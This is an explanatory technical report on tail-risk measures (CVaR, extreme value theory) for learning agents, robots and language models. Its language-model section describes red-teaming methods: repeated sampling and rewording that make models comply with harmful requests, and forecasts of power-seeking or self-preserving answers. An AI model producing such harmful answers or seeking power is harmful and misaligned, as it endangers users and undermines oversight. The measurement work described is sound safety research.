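Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not cover most learning agents. Lam and Meesena's closest test used a small network that classified telescope images. The goal was more than 80% accuracy, with at least 99% of correct answers staying correct when noise changed the input. For the safe start, they altered a trained network so that it nearly always gave the same answer, which made it robust but inaccurate.

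Ordinary gradient descent reached the goal from the safe start at two step sizes but never from the original network. The original network's best result, 79.5% accuracy with 98.6% of answers surviving, narrowly missed it. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps, reached the goal at three step sizes from the safe start and two from the original network. The rescaling limits the oversized steps that cause overshooting. Many agents already train with Adam, so they may gain less from a safe start than the normal example suggests.

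Safe starts address a different problem from CeSoR, which begins with the mean and becomes cautious later, so the two need not conflict. If a very cautious agent minimises CVaR alone, its occasional better episodes fall outside the worst fraction alpha, so it learns nothing from them and may stay very cautious. Lam and Meesena's objective also includes the mean loss, which rewards the agent for those better episodes. A designer who wants to start from a cautious policy should therefore keep the mean in the objective.

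Lam and Meesena's theory also assumes light tails, meaning that the probability of a loss falls at least roughly exponentially as the loss grows, as in a normal distribution. Many financial losses and natural disasters have heavy tails, with probabilities that fall more like a power of the loss. They leave heavy tails to separate work, so their guarantee does not cover these losses.

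## How far into the tail can data reach?

If a policy fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. A designer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that a policy fails less than once in a million trials. If one trial fails, the designer needs about 4.7 million in total.

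The delivery company in an earlier example had to keep its risk per trip to about one in a million to hold its total risk over 10,000 trips at 1%. Demonstrating this by driving would take three million trips, 300 times as many as the company planned. At ten minutes a trip, one robot would need 57 years of nonstop driving. A simulator is faster, but the resulting limit on risk applies only to the simulator. The count also starts again whenever the designer retrains the policy. The trials have to resemble real use too, so three million trips in one dry summer would be poor evidence about the risk on ice.

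Measuring a small probability takes even more data than putting a limit on it. Lam and Meesena give the relative error of a single trial as √((1 − p)/p), and averaging over n trials divides this by √n. For a probability of one in a million, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million trials. With far fewer than a million trials, the estimate is usually zero, so a penalty based on it is also zero, however large λ is.

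### How wrong can an estimated CVaR be?

Plan C loses 10,000 with probability 0.01%. If we estimate its 5% CVaR from 10,000 runs, we average the worst 500, so each disaster in the sample adds 20 to the estimate. The true value is 20, but the estimate is 0 with probability 37%, 20 with probability 37%, and 40 or more with probability 26%.

There is a general bound for losses between 0 and K that follow a continuous distribution. David Brown proved in 2007 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

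true CVaR_alpha ≤ estimated CVaR_alpha + K × √(5 log(3/δ)/(alpha × n)).

A cautious designer should add the last term to the estimate as a margin. The table lists this margin for 100,000 runs at 95% confidence.

| Alpha | Runs in the tail | Margin to add |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 6% of K |
| 1% | 1,000 | 14% of K |
| 0.1% | 100 | 45% of K |
| 0.01% | 10 | More than K |

Making alpha 100 times smaller makes the margin ten times larger. At 0.01% the bound is useless, because the designer already knew that the CVaR was at most K. Brown's bound has to hold for the least favourable distribution, so the actual error is usually smaller than the margin. Still, the number of runs in the tail, alpha × n, limits the accuracy.

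### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory makes it possible to use more of the data. Hydrologists and insurers use it to estimate floods and claims larger than any on record. They choose a threshold u that a fair number of losses exceed, fit a curve to the excesses over u, and extend the curve to larger losses.

A theorem from the 1970s, due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, supplies the curve. For most common continuous distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

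P(L > u + y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly the probability of larger losses falls. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), so the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, as a power of the loss. The variance is infinite if ξ is at least 1/2, and the mean is infinite if ξ is at least 1.

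Let ζ be the probability that L exceeds u. Multiplying the formula by ζ, setting the result equal to alpha and solving for the loss gives

VaR_alpha = u + (β/ξ) × ((ζ/alpha)^ξ − 1).

The excesses over VaR are again generalised Pareto, with the same ξ and a scale of β + ξ(VaR_alpha − u). Their mean is this scale divided by 1 − ξ. Adding it to VaR gives, for ξ below 1,

CVaR_alpha = (VaR_alpha + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

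Suppose 5% of losses exceed u = 10, and β = 5. The table shows how much depends on ξ.

| ξ | VaR at 1% | VaR at 0.01% | CVaR at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 41 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 53 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 224 | 447 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 1,497 | 14,900 |

The four tails look much alike at the 1% level, where a moderate sample has plenty of data, but their CVaRs differ by a factor of more than 300 at the 0.01% level.

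A sample of 1,000 runs contains about 50 losses above the threshold. With k such losses, the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.21 here if ξ is 0.5. A designer whose estimate is 0.5 can't rule out 0.1 or 0.9, and the CVaR could be 63 or 14,900. With 100,000 runs, the plausible range for ξ narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54. If β stays at 5, the CVaR could still be anywhere from about 350 to 590.

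If the threshold is too low, the excesses may not follow the formula, and if it is too high, few are left to fit. Extrapolation also assumes that extreme losses follow the same pattern as moderate ones. Plan C loses either nothing or 10,000, so it has no moderate losses to fit. If a robot's scrapes come from tight corners and its fatal crashes from brake failure, a curve fitted to the scrapes won't predict the crashes.

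### Learning with a fitted tail

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, built a learning method on these formulas. Each update works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes and try 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of the losses. A series of goodness-of-fit tests picks the lowest acceptable one.
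2. Fit ξ and β to the excesses and calculate CVaR from the formula. Reject any fit with ξ above 0.9, where the formula becomes unstable, and use the plain average of the worst runs if no threshold works.
3. Change one policy parameter slightly, rerun the episodes with the same random numbers and the same threshold, and calculate CVaR again.
4. Use the difference to decide which way to move that parameter.

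The first test used made-up losses that follow a generalised Pareto distribution exactly. The policy was a single number that set the scale of the losses. The agent minimised CVaR at 0.2% with 2,000 runs per update, so a plain average of the worst runs used only four of them. The agent reached the best policy faster with the fitted tail than with the plain average for all three values of ξ (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and the advantage grew with ξ. This is the ideal case for the method, because it fits the same type of distribution that the losses follow.

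In the second, more realistic test, a bank has sold a call option, so it must pay out if a stock rises above a set price. It can offset this risk by trading the stock and other options, but the other options are expensive, so the policy chooses what share of one type of risk to cancel. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths found that the best share was about 0.60. The fitted-tail method came much closer to that share than plain averaging, especially with 1,000 paths per update, where the worst 0.1% is a single path. Neither method settled on the best share, which Davar and colleagues attribute to bias in small samples.

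Step 3 needs a new batch for every parameter, which rules out neural networks. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoided this by differentiating the CVaR formula directly, so one batch gives the slope for every parameter. They trained networks to hedge a call option on a stock whose price occasionally jumps, with alpha at 0.1%. The table compares the remaining losses on ordinary price paths and on extreme ones, where the option's payout is in the top 0.1%.

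| Test paths | Measure | Plain CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 100,000 ordinary | Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| 3,000 extreme | Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail also did better on extreme paths when trained on 50,000 to 400,000 paths. But doing better on the paths with the largest payouts doesn't guarantee a lower CVaR, because a policy's own worst 0.1% may include other paths. In a separate comparison, both methods had about the same CVaR after 20 passes through the training data, although the fitted tail got there faster. The results on the two test sets also look inconsistent. About 100 of the ordinary paths should be extreme, and about five of those should cost the plain policy more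 than 49, yet its largest loss there was only 50.

There is a more basic problem with how Pérez Mendoza and Godin estimate ξ. They match the mean m and variance s² of the excesses, which gives

estimated ξ = 1/2 − m²/(2s²).

This estimate of ξ is below 1/2 for any data, so the designer can't use it to detect a tail with ξ = 0.8, or an infinite variance or mean. Davar and colleagues used the same estimate in their hedging test because it was more stable than the alternative.

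*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a fitted tail to constrain an agent's costs. The agent fits a curve to the amounts by which costs exceed their mean, adds a high quantile of that curve to the mean, and keeps the total below a set limit. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks with a limit of 25, the agent soon brought its average cost under the limit and kept it there. It earned a similar reward to a standard method that limits only the mean. The fit needed only ten samples in one task and about 20 in another.

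With 20 excesses and a true ξ of 0.5, the standard error of ξ is about 0.34, so the fitted tail must have been very rough and may have worked mainly as a safety margin. The agent also reuses old episodes by multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old one's, which can turn a cost of 100 into a cost of 50 that never occurred. This reweighting preserves averages but not the shape of the tail. Gao and colleagues report that the fit can also be poor when extreme costs are not much larger than normal ones.

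### When the mean is infinite

A loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x of at least 1, has a ξ of 1. If we cap the loss at K, its mean is 1 + log K. This grows without limit as K rises, so the mean without a cap is infinite. CVaR is never below the mean, so it is infinite at every alpha. If a second plan has losses twice as large, its mean and CVaR are also infinite, so an agent that minimises either one can't rank the two plans, even though the second is worse.

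The agent would not notice this from its data, because the average of any sample is finite, though it tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

Switching to another coherent measure cannot avoid the problem. Delbaen proved in 2000 that if a model's outcomes can be divided indefinitely into less likely events, no coherent measure gives a finite value to every random loss. The proof starts by assuming that such a measure exists. By the dual representation, there is then a distribution Q whose average loss is never above the measured risk. We divide the outcomes into two halves, each with probability 1/2 under the agent's model. At least one half has probability 1/2 or more under Q. We keep that half and divide it the same way, repeatedly. After n divisions, the remaining set has probability 1/2^n under the model and at least 1/2^n under Q.

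Let the loss be 4^n for outcomes that survive exactly n divisions. The loss is finite with probability 1, but its average under Q is at least 4^n/2^n = 2^n for every n. The average is therefore infinite, and the measured risk must be infinite too. A designer therefore has to exclude some losses or accept that some risk scores will be infinite.

VaR stays finite, so it can still rank such plans. At 5%, the loss above has a VaR of 20 and the doubled loss has a VaR of 40. But when the mean is infinite, diversifying can raise VaR. Yuyu Chen, Paul Embrechts and Ruodu Wang proved that if several independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with an infinite mean, splitting an investment among them makes the total loss more likely to exceed any given level than putting everything into one. The loss above has a 10% chance of exceeding 10, while the average of two independent copies has an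 11.5% chance.

Diversification increases the risk here because a single huge loss dominates the total. Holding half of each of two risks means a loss in one must be twice as large to do the same damage. With ordinary tails, a loss that large is much less likely. With ξ = 1, it is only half as likely, and having two risks cancels that reduction. The added chance that moderate losses in both produce the same damage then makes the split position riskier. The effect is stronger with a larger ξ. The usual advice to spread a dangerous activity over many independent sites is wrong for losses like these, unless the total damage has an upper limit that losses can readily reach.

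### The dismal theorem and the choice of a bound

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change can produce infinite averages even when the underlying risk has a thin tail. Suppose future consumption is exp(−Y), so a large Y is a disaster. In a common model of utility, the value of one more unit of consumption is then exp(ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average of exp(ηY) is finite.

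But nobody knows the spread exactly. If we estimate it from a limited number of observations, starting with no firm view about it, our predictions for Y follow a Student's t distribution. The tail of that distribution falls like a power of Y, while exp(ηY) grows exponentially, so the average of exp(ηY) is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner but never exponential. This is Weitzman's dismal theorem, which, taken literally, implies that society should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little more in the worst futures.

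The expectation is the same as in the entropic risk measure, with Y as the loss and η in place of θ. An agent that minimises the entropic measure or EVaR would therefore face the same problem if it fully accounted for uncertainty about the spread of its losses. Every plan might have infinite risk, no matter how much data the agent had collected.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The infinity disappears if people would accept a tiny chance of ruin for some finite compensation. People do accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which supports Nordhaus. But this doesn't settle how large the compensation should be, and Weitzman's main point was that the result of the analysis can depend heavily on that choice.

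The same is true of an AI agent with bounded losses. Suppose a plan has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident, and the loss from an accident exceeds x with probability 1/√x for any x of at least 1. The alternative is a certain loss of 1. If the designer caps losses at a million, the plan's mean loss is about 0.2 and the agent accepts the risk. With a cap of a billion, the mean is about 6.3 and the agent takes the certain loss. The ranking changes at a cap of about 25 million. The plan's loss exceeds that level once in 50 million runs, so no realistic test would show the designer whether the cap should be above or below it.

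Real harms have limits. A delivery robot can't injure more people than it can reach, and a company can't lose more money than exists. A cap based on facts like these is a sensible part of the model, unlike one chosen only to keep an algorithm stable. But a higher cap requires more data. The margin in Brown's bound is proportional to the cap K and shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so raising the cap from a million to a billion means a million times as many runs are needed for the same margin.

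### Rare behaviour in language models

People send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour appears about 1,000 times daily, but a test of 100,000 responses would probably miss it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which a new model writes the next response in past conversations, with identifying details removed, and the developer checks the results. The developer can then state expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with what users encounter. This makes the tests more realistic, but each response is still only one trial. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) points out that the method loses resolution as behaviours become rarer.

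Testers can also miss rare harmful answers by sampling only one answer to each question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. By importance sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights.

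Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to go much further into the tail. They asked how often a random input would make a tiny model, with one to four layers, output a particular token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples and found that they ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling nearly always gave an estimate of zero.

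One of Wu and Hilton's methods records the model's internal activations on 65,536 real samples, splits each into two parts, and recombines every first part with every second part to make about four billion synthetic samples. It doesn't need to find an input that triggers the token, but it is valid only if the two parts are independent, which they usually aren't. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it has to find triggering inputs, which can be hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

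*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), applies a technique called multilevel splitting to the same problem. If 10% of samples reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on for six levels, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but the estimator only has to measure a 10% chance at each level. Their version was more accurate than recombination in two of three small models when over- and underestimates counted about equally, and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a designer checking for catastrophes may reasonably prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

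Eshra and colleagues applied splitting to full-size models using only ordinary queries. They tested ten open models for overlong and repetitive output, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong output. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimated probabilities change considerably with the choice of that model. These probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, though Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

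Forecasting requires more of the data because the events haven't happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test query produces a given bad output, then use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. In their formula, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.01% for the riskiest of 100 queries and 0.1% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about 2%.

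Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, versus 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

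They also forecast how often a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability of that answer was off by 0.14 on average, slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for unseen queries and found it reliable, but they split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random between the test set and the unseen set. Rewording a request can greatly change the risk. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the riskiest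 of 25 innocuous paraphrases.

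## Do such agents avoid the worst outcomes in tests?

Tests of tail objectives mostly measure the worst tenth of episodes, because one-in-a-million disasters almost never appear in a test of practical size. Results are mixed even for these less rare outcomes. Several agents contained losses in their worst episodes, but a limit on average cost or a simple safety filter often worked equally well.

Tetteh and Fleming made the broadest comparison, using Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and receives a penalty for each step in which it violates a safety rule, for example by being inside a hazard. In its locomotion tasks, a simulated body has to run, and each step above a speed limit adds a penalty of 1. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on the total penalty is 25 per episode. After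 training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its 10% CVaR, the average total penalty in the ten worst episodes, was at most 25.

### Five standard methods on navigation tasks

They began with five widely used methods that limit only the mean cost.

| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
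| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

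None of the nine policies in the table stays within budget in its worst tenth of episodes, where costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But eight of them also exceed the budget on average, so the mean alone would have been enough to reject them. The exception, CPO on PointGoal1, was within budget on average but hardly did the task.

A later test on a box-pushing task, PointPush1, gives a clearer example. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a 10% CVaR, the mean over the worst tenth of episodes, of 76. That tenth contributed about 7.6 of the overall mean of 8, which is nearly all the cost.

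### Stronger constraints did not help

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

- The agent pursued reward only in states from which it predicted it could stay safe, and otherwise worked on reducing violations.
- The agent's state included its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- The penalty weight followed the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean.
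- The agent predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action and paid a penalty for the upper tail.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. CVaR on PointButton1 stayed between 200 and 420.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest, as one explanation, that hazards lie in places the robot has to cross, so penalizing dangerous moves also discourages useful ones. That would explain the lost return but not the high costs. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that started outside them and stayed put would incur no cost. That policy would be useless but tail-safe, and training didn't produce even that. This looks more like a failure of learning than a hard trade-off between reward and safety.

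Results from Chemingui and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained agents on PointGoal1 for ten million steps, ten times as long, and measured the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the same budget of 25. Each cell below gives that share, followed by the average return in those episodes. SteinGate is their method, and EVO is the method by Gao and colleagues that fits a curve to the tail of the costs.

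| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%; 19.2 | 98.8%; 3.7 | 98.7%; 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%; 22.9 | 99.7%; 3.2 | 99.8%; 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%; 47.2 | 99.0%; 44.3 | 99.2%; 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%; 18.2 | 99.5%; 15.6 | 99.7%; 16.8 |

On PointGoal1, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within budget and earned about half of CPO's return, which is a large loss but not a collapse. The comparison isn't exact, because the share of episodes within budget doesn't measure how far the others exceeded it. If the remaining 1.3% of episodes each had a cost of 200, they alone would bring the 10% CVaR to 26, just over the budget.

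The table also shows that EVO earned about a fifth as much reward as CPO on PointGoal1, which qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding that EVO earned about as much as a method that limits only the mean.

### Locomotion was much easier

Tetteh and Fleming built an agent called OQ-SAC, which is penalized for the average of the worst quarter of its predicted costs. During training, it also tries actions that might turn out better than predicted. In their main comparison, they tested it on four locomotion tasks against two standard methods and WCSAC, an older method that estimates CVaR by assuming that costs follow a bell curve. Each cell gives the return, followed by CVaR at 10%.

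| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 | 2,756; 0 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 | −683; 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 | 481; 34 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 | 1,016; 180 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth run had a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, its return was about 12% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, but it incurred no cost. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two standard methods were tail-safe, and all had average returns below 8.

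A further test suggests that the CVaR penalty does not explain the locomotion results. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail in OQ-SAC's penalty with the mean and retrained it on HalfCheetah and Hopper. It was still tail-safe in every run, and on Hopper it earned more reward than with the CVaR penalty (1,246 against 877). WCSAC, which did use CVaR, had a very bad tail on Hopper. The likely reason is that an agent that learns to run just below the speed limit incurs no cost, so the mean and the tail reach zero together.

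Tightening the limit on mean cost can also control the tail. When costs are never negative, CVaR_alpha(L) ≤ E[L]/alpha, so any policy with a mean cost of at most 2.5 has a 10% CVaR of at most 25. In single runs with mean limits of 10 and 5, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, but PPO-Lagrangian only on Hopper. However, the best tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,693, about 40% less than OQ-SAC.

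OQ-SAC also used a fixed penalty weight chosen separately for each task, while the standard methods adjusted theirs during training. The experiments don't show how much of OQ-SAC's advantage came from this difference.

### When is the tail controllable?

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that an agent can limit its worst outcomes when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes they examined and in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with a median return above 2,900 in both. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return.

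Part of this is true by definition. If the 10% CVaR is at most 25, at least 90% of episodes must be within budget, so frequent safe episodes follow from a safe tail and can't explain it. The idea would be more useful as a prediction. A designer could count how often a lightly constrained agent is both safe and successful, then test whether that count forecasts what happens when the constraint tightens.

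In one experiment, Tetteh and Fleming came closer to testing a cause by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and training OQ-SAC once for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

Tail costs rose steadily with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards. In that run the agent failed to learn the task, yet it had the highest share of episodes within budget. The six episodes over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116. Even a single hazard put the tail over budget, so the experiment does not show at what hazard level the agent could keep it within budget.

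Tetteh and Fleming also acknowledge that all their successes were in locomotion tasks and all their failures in navigation tasks. But Chemingui and colleagues used circle tasks, which are navigation tasks that restrict where the robot may move. On these, SteinGate kept more than 99% of episodes within budget while earning only 2% to 8% less than CPO. On the two goal tasks, it earned 45% to 49% less. Navigation itself is therefore not the obstacle, and the layout of the hazards seems to matter more.

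All of these results come from small samples. Most of Tetteh and Fleming's averages come from three training runs, and each run's CVaR is computed from ten episodes. The robots also used simple sensor readings instead of camera images and had only one kind of cost to control.

### A network-defence test where CVaR did badly

In one computer security test, training with a tail objective appears to have made catastrophes more common. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network against an intruder over 500 steps. An episode counted as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded 8, which Silva takes as a sign that the intruder had taken over many machines. The table converts the paper's rewards to losses, so lower numbers are better.

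| Policy | Episodes | Mean loss | CVaR at 10% | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140 | 6,792 | 8,984 | 0% |
| Random actions | 140 | 5,149 | 6,737 | 10.7% |
| Plain learner | 200 | 3,937 | 6,226 | 1.5% |
| Learner with CVaR reweighting | 100 | 5,131 | 6,509 | 9.0% |
| Learner with cost constraints | 600 | 6,992 | 9,694 | 0% |

The CVaR learner used only the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch. It had nine catastrophes in 100 episodes, compared with three in 200 for the plain learner. If the episodes were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 4% to 16% for the CVaR learner and 0.3% to 4% for the plain learner, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced a quite different rate.

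The CVaR learner also trained for half as long and discarded most of its experience. Its mean loss was almost the same as that of random actions, so it had probably learned very little. Silva similarly concludes that 100 episodes did not contain enough variety for the reweighting to work. The result shows that adding CVaR to a learner doesn't guarantee a lower catastrophe rate, but not that a well-trained CVaR agent causes more catastrophes.

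There is also a mismatch between the agent's objective, which reweights the episode's total loss, and Silva's count of catastrophes, which depend on the alert level. Doing nothing led to no catastrophes but produced a far heavier tail of losses than the plain learner did. Even an agent that minimised CVaR perfectly might therefore have done poorly on the catastrophe count.

Silva's preferred approach is to constrain operational costs, such as how often the agents take machines offline to restore them. With a budget of 50 restorations per episode, the plain learner averaged 316 and went over budget every time. The constrained learner averaged 15.5 and went over budget in only two of 600 episodes. However, doing nothing required no restorations and had a lower mean loss and a lower CVaR than the constrained learner.

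### Robots among moving obstacles

Tests of robot planners offer better evidence for CVaR, partly because a collision is easy to define. Suganda and Hu ran 100 randomised simulations of each method in two settings, a crowd of 30 moving obstacles and a corridor with 12 obstacles where forecasts of their movement became less reliable as the robot advanced.

| Method | Collisions in crowd | Collisions in corridor | Reached goal in corridor |
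|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety filter | 81% | 97% | 3% |
| TEB, a standard planner | 15% | 34% | 66% |
| ICP, a planner with calibrated forecasts | 37% | 20% | 80% |
| Filter with calibration and CVaR | 4% | 12% | 79% |
| The same, replanning at regular intervals | Not tested | 9% | 81% |
| The same, replanning when tail risk is high | 3% | 2% | 86% |

Calibration widens the robot's safety margins when its recent forecasts have been wrong too often. The last row is the full method, which also replans when its current plan exceeds the risk budget. It replanned about as often as the version that replans at regular intervals, so its advantage came from replanning at better moments. The difference between 9% and 2% is only seven trials in 100, but all the replanning methods faced the same obstacle movements, which makes the comparison more reliable.

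Suganda and Hu also tested CVaR and calibration separately in the corridor. Adding CVaR to the basic filter without calibration raised the success rate only from 3% to 4%. Calibration alone raised it to 58%, and the two together raised it to 79%. CVaR therefore helped a lot only when the robot had realistic estimates of its forecasting errors. Safety also lengthened successful trips, which were about 10% longer with the full method than with TEB in the crowd and 16% longer in the corridor.

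Each method then ran ten trials on a real wheeled robot. The basic filter collided every time. The filter with calibration and CVaR reached the goal six times and collided twice, while the full method reached the goal nine times and collided once. The obstacles existed only in software, and one collision in ten trials is compatible with a true collision rate from below 1% to about 45%. The trials show that the full method can run on a real robot, but they provide little evidence of how safe it is.

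Han and Zhu compared CVaR more directly with an average. They ran several versions of their planner 60 times each in simulated bottlenecks.

| Version | Reached goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR with filter | 100% | 0% |
| Average risk with filter | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| CVaR without filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |

Using CVaR instead of the average made a difference of one collision in 60 runs, which could easily be luck. Removing the filter caused 28 collisions. In a separate test, adding the filter to a standard navigation system cut collisions from 46.7% to 3.3%. The filter doesn't calculate CVaR. Most of the safety in these tests seems to come from checking the next few moves.

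The planner did worse on DynaBARN, a public benchmark not built around the problem. By the official measure, the planner succeeded in 80% of runs, while two established planners, DWA and TEB, succeeded in 97% and 93%. The planner's own monitor recorded a collision in 20% of runs. The logs for DWA and TEB have no data from such a monitor, so this test does not show which planner was safer.

### Language models and chains of agents

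The same idea applies to language models if each output gets a score for harm. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned models to improve the worst-scoring share of their outputs, aiming for less toxic text and fewer negative film reviews. They reported better results in the tail than from ordinary fine-tuning. Toxic text is a convenient test because it is common enough to train on. This kind of training is much harder to apply to a model's rarest and most dangerous answers, because a training batch will probably contain none of them.

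Later work moves from single models to workflows in which several agents each do part of one job. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) describes a workflow as a graph in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a team that can do the whole task. In one example, the task is to plot a country's literacy rate over fifty years. One agent fetches the data from either UNESCO or the World Bank, and another writes the code for the chart. Each agent's loss is the amount of information it made up, as judged by another language model.

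The goal is to find the team with the lowest VaR, where a team's loss is the largest loss of any member, not the sum. Using the largest loss makes sense when one serious failure spoils the job, but it treats a team with one bad output the same as a team with five.

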